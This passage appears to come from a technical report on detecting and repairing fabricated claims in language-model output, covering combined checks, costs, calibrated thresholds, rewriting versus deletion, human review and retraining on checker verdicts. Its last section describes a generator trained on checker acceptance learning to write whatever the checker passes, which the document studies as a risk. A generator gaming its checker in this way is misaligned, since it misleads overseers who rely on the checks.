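Checks are more likely to make independent mistakes when they use different evidence. A registry of court cases has gaps because of how its operators collect cases, which is unrelated to a language model's training. Searching the registry can expose an invented case that resampling would miss because the generator names it every time.

Someone who combines two checks has to decide whether one flag is enough to act on. Suppose each check catches 80% of 500 fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of 9,500 sound claims.

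| Rule | Fabrications caught | Sound claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Either check flags, independent mistakes | 480 | 1,805 | 21% |
| Both checks flag, independent mistakes | 320 | 95 | 77% |
| Either rule, identical mistakes | 400 | 950 | 30% |

Acting on a flag from either of two checks suits a user who mainly fears missed fabrications, while requiring a flag from both suits one with little time for false alarms. If the checks make identical mistakes, both rules give the same results and the money spent on the second check is wasted.

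It usually makes sense to run the cheap checks first. The order below is approximate because the reported costs use different units and some are several years old.

| Check | What it can expose | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registry look-up or exact text search | Invented cases, altered quotations | No language model needed |
| Generator's word probabilities | Uncertain guesses | No extra model call |
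| Small document checker | Claims the source doesn't support | $0.24 for 13,000 claims (MiniCheck) |
| Resampling | Guesses that change between runs | Ten extra answers per question (semantic entropy) |
| Web search with a small model | False claims with public evidence against them | 79 seconds per claim (ClaimCheck) |
| Human review | Errors that need expertise or judgment | $4 per biography (FActScore) |

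*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that running detectors in sequence, starting with the cheapest, cost about 72% as much as running all of them on every case. The first detector used the generator's word probabilities and caught 57% of the cases, so only the rest needed further checks.

The saving will be smaller when fabrications are rare. If only a flag ends the sequence and 5% of claims are fabrications, even a perfect first check leaves 95% of the claims for the next one. To save more, an early check must also be able to clear claims, which is safe only if it verifies every part of the claim. Finding a case in a registry, for example, doesn't show that a quotation from it is real.

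Resampling can also be cheaper with several models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) compared samples from a group of models with samples from each member alone. The group it highlights detected hallucinations better than any single member and cost less, because some samples came from cheaper models.

Another way to save money is to run a second checker only when the first is unsure. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, using cheap models that return a fixed verdict and a probability instead of writing text. The most accurate of three such models judged each claim first and passed it to the next model only when its confidence was low. On answers with a source document, this reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6% at no more than about 3% of the cost of the general model GPT-6 Sol, which reached 82.7%.

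A majority vote of the same three models did worse than the best of them on three of the five types of error, including this one. When only the uncertain cases were passed on, the best model still decided the rest. This brought little or no improvement on contradictions within an answer or violations of instructions, where the models' confidence was a less reliable guide. Liu and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the test items, although choosing them on separate items lowered the scores by at most about half a point.

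### Where to set the threshold

Once the checks have produced a score, the user has to decide how high it must be to raise a flag. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is a fabrication, *C*_miss the cost of passing a fabrication and *C*_alarm the cost of flagging a sound claim. Passing the claim has an expected cost of *q* × *C*_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*_alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

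- *q* > *C*_alarm / (*C*_alarm + *C*_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a user should flag any claim with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being fabricated, including one that is 90% likely to be sound. When 5% of all claims are fabrications, a claim is already at about that threshold before it is checked, so the checker mainly helps by identifying claims that are safe enough to pass.

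Which of two checkers is better also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. On answers with source documents, one of Liu and colleagues' cheap models and GPT-6 Sol had almost the same balanced accuracy. But the cheap model missed 31.5% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If 5% of answers are faulty, the two models' errors do equal harm when a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. Leaving aside the price of running the models, GPT-6 Sol is the better choice only above that ratio.

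The formula works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the claims with a score of 5% are fabrications. Many scores are not calibrated. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to estimate the probability that a source supported each claim in an answer, then compared the scores with human annotations on 6,921 claims. Of the claims that the model gave less than a 10% chance of being supported, more than 90% should have been unsupported, but annotators had marked only 46% as unsupported.

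The same data show how the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The last two columns give the total harm from all mistakes, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| Flag if the support score is below | Unsupported claims missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 254 | 1,098 | 2,368 | 6,178 |
| 0.5 | 171 | 1,549 | 2,404 | 4,969 |
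| 0.9 | 108 | 2,217 | 2,757 | 4,377 |

The threshold of 0.1 has the highest F1 score, the usual measure in research, but it is the most expensive of the three when a miss costs 20. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked.

To calibrate a score, the user groups labelled claims with similar scores and counts the fabrications in each group. Calibrating near a threshold of 5% takes many labels. If 10 of 200 claims in a group are fabrications, the true share could be between about 3% and 9%.

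A calibrated score can become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a checker's scores are correct on test data in which half the claims are fabrications. If only 5% of the claims in ordinary text are fabrications, the odds of fabrication at any given score are one-nineteenth as high. A score of 50% then corresponds to a probability of 5%, so someone who flags every score above 5% will raise far too many false alarms. This calculation assumes that the checker otherwise behaves the same on both kinds of text.

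A checker's confidence can also be a poor guide to its mistakes. GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 90%, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. A system that rechecks only verdicts below 90% confidence would miss those errors.

### Deleting, rewriting or withholding

A flag improves an answer only if the system or a person acts on it. Deleting the flagged claim is the simplest response, but it can also remove true information. In an example from Mulakkayala and colleagues, a summary said that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the 15-year term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the part about prison.

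They compared three repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The system split each answer into claims and repaired those with a support score below 0.5. It accepted a replacement or rewritten claim only if it passed another check and added no names, dates or numbers missing from the source. Otherwise the system tried a simpler repair, and deleted the claim as a last resort. The last column comes from a Llama model that judged the whole answers.

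| Repair | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with text from the source | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content, and rewriting kept the most claims. Two other judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the percentages are unreliable because the Llama judge also found unsupported content in 78% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

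At the threshold of 0.5, only 40% of the flagged claims that could be compared with the annotations were unsupported, so most deletions removed claims the annotators had accepted. The system also edited 83.5% of the clean answers. Keeping more text isn't always better. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu, and this counted as keeping the claim.

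*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tracked individual claims through repeated rewriting. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the smaller model rejected, up to three times. The team tested four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, for a total of 1,920 final answers.

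The checker flagged 606 claims in the first drafts, and a manual audit found that 284 (47%) were real errors. Many of these recurred across runs, leaving 59 distinct errors. Rewriting fully corrected 38 of them (64%) and weakened eight into claims that were easier to defend. However, of 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, rewriting made 15 false. The audit found 49 real errors among the rejected claims that remained in the final answers, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%).

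Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers still contained a real error, but that figure counts only errors the checker was still flagging. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five wrong, which implies that about 3.2% of all accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong. The checker caught 284 errors in the first drafts, so by that estimate it missed more than it caught, although the uncertainty range for missed errors is 95 to 963.

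One run of the process caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. But each run apparently started with a new answer, so a run may have missed some errors because its answer didn't contain them.

Whether rewriting works also depends on the model doing it. Jang and colleagues gave four models their own answers to medical questions, along with the errors a judge had found in them. For exam questions, the models also received the reference text that each failed claim had been checked against. GPT-5.4-mini's rewrites had 53% fewer factual contradictions, and Qwen3-32B's had 19% fewer. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, didn't improve measurably. The same judge scored the rewrites, so the test can't show what happened to errors the judge had missed.

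Withholding the whole answer avoids the risk of a bad rewrite, but it can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then withholds 30 answers, half of them wrong. The accuracy of the answers it gives rises from 80% to 93% (65 of 70), but users get 65 correct answers instead of 80. Withholding also wastes long answers, since even a good checker will often flag something in a correct one.

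Rewriting also needs two measures. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting how many claims gained support and how much of the answer's original supported content survived, since a system could otherwise score well by deleting nearly everything.

### Sending flags to a person

A human reviewer can look for further evidence and tell a harmless change of wording from a real error, but can also make mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' annotation project, a single trained annotator judged sentences correctly about 77% of the time. Suppose a reviewer has that accuracy on both fabrications and sound claims, and receives 1,350 flags, 400 of which are real fabrications. The reviewer would confirm 308 fabrications, wrongly clear 92, and wrongly confirm about 220 sound claims.

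Real reviewers may do better or worse than this. Annotators in such projects have instructions and time to read the source, while an employee with hundreds of flags to clear may skim. Reviewers may also start to dismiss flags if most turn out to be false alarms. It makes sense to show reviewers the relevant passage with each flag, and to have two people review claims where a mistake would have serious consequences.

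Disagreement between checkers can help a person choose which claims to review. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck 300 claims that the smaller checker had accepted, and GPT-5.4 disputed 11. The doctor found errors in three of those 11, compared with two of 89 claims drawn from those on which the models agreed. A reviewer would therefore find errors much faster among the disputed claims.

But most of the missed errors would remain. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second checker could catch the majority, since GPT-5.4 had rejected three of the five errors the doctor found. But the doctor reviewed every disputed claim and less than a third of the others. With a correction for this difference, the disputed claims account for only about a third of the missed errors. Five errors are too few for a precise figure, and GPT-5.4 may have been a poor second checker because it had also written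 the answers.

For this reason, a person should also review a random sample of the claims that every checker passed.

### Training the generator on the verdicts

A company may also use the flags to improve the generator, for example by training it on corrected versions of rejected answers. This may not reduce the kinds of errors that the checker misses, because those errors never produce corrections to train on.

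Suppose a generator makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims. Sixty are wrong dates, which the checker always catches, and 40 are misattributed quotations, which it always misses. If training removes 50 of the wrong dates, the checker reports 10 errors instead of 60, a drop of 83%. The true number of errors falls by only half, from 100 to 50, and the checker misses 40 of the remaining 50. Its recall has dropped from 60% to 20%, even though the checker hasn't changed.

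The generator could also make fewer of the errors that the checker misses, if learning to get dates right makes it more careful with quotations. Training could equally make those errors worse if it rewards every answer the checker accepts. A misattributed quotation would then earn the same reward as a correct one, and the generator would learn to write whatever the checker accepts.

Rajput and colleagues included this second kind of training in their simulation. When the generator also learned from the answers the checker had accepted, 30% of the delivered answers were wrong at the end, compared with 25% when it learned only from corrections.

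The researchers also simulated two remedies. Using four checkers with independent blind spots lowered the error rate from 25% to 14%, but required four checks per answer. Comparing a random 40% of answers with the truth, and training on the errors this found, lowered the rate only to 22%, because the checker could already judge most of those answers. These percentages depend on the simulation's design and may be quite different for real models.

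A company that trains a model on a checker's verdicts should keep some human-labelled examples out of training and use them to remeasure the checker's error rates after each round, because the checker can't measure which errors it systematically misses.
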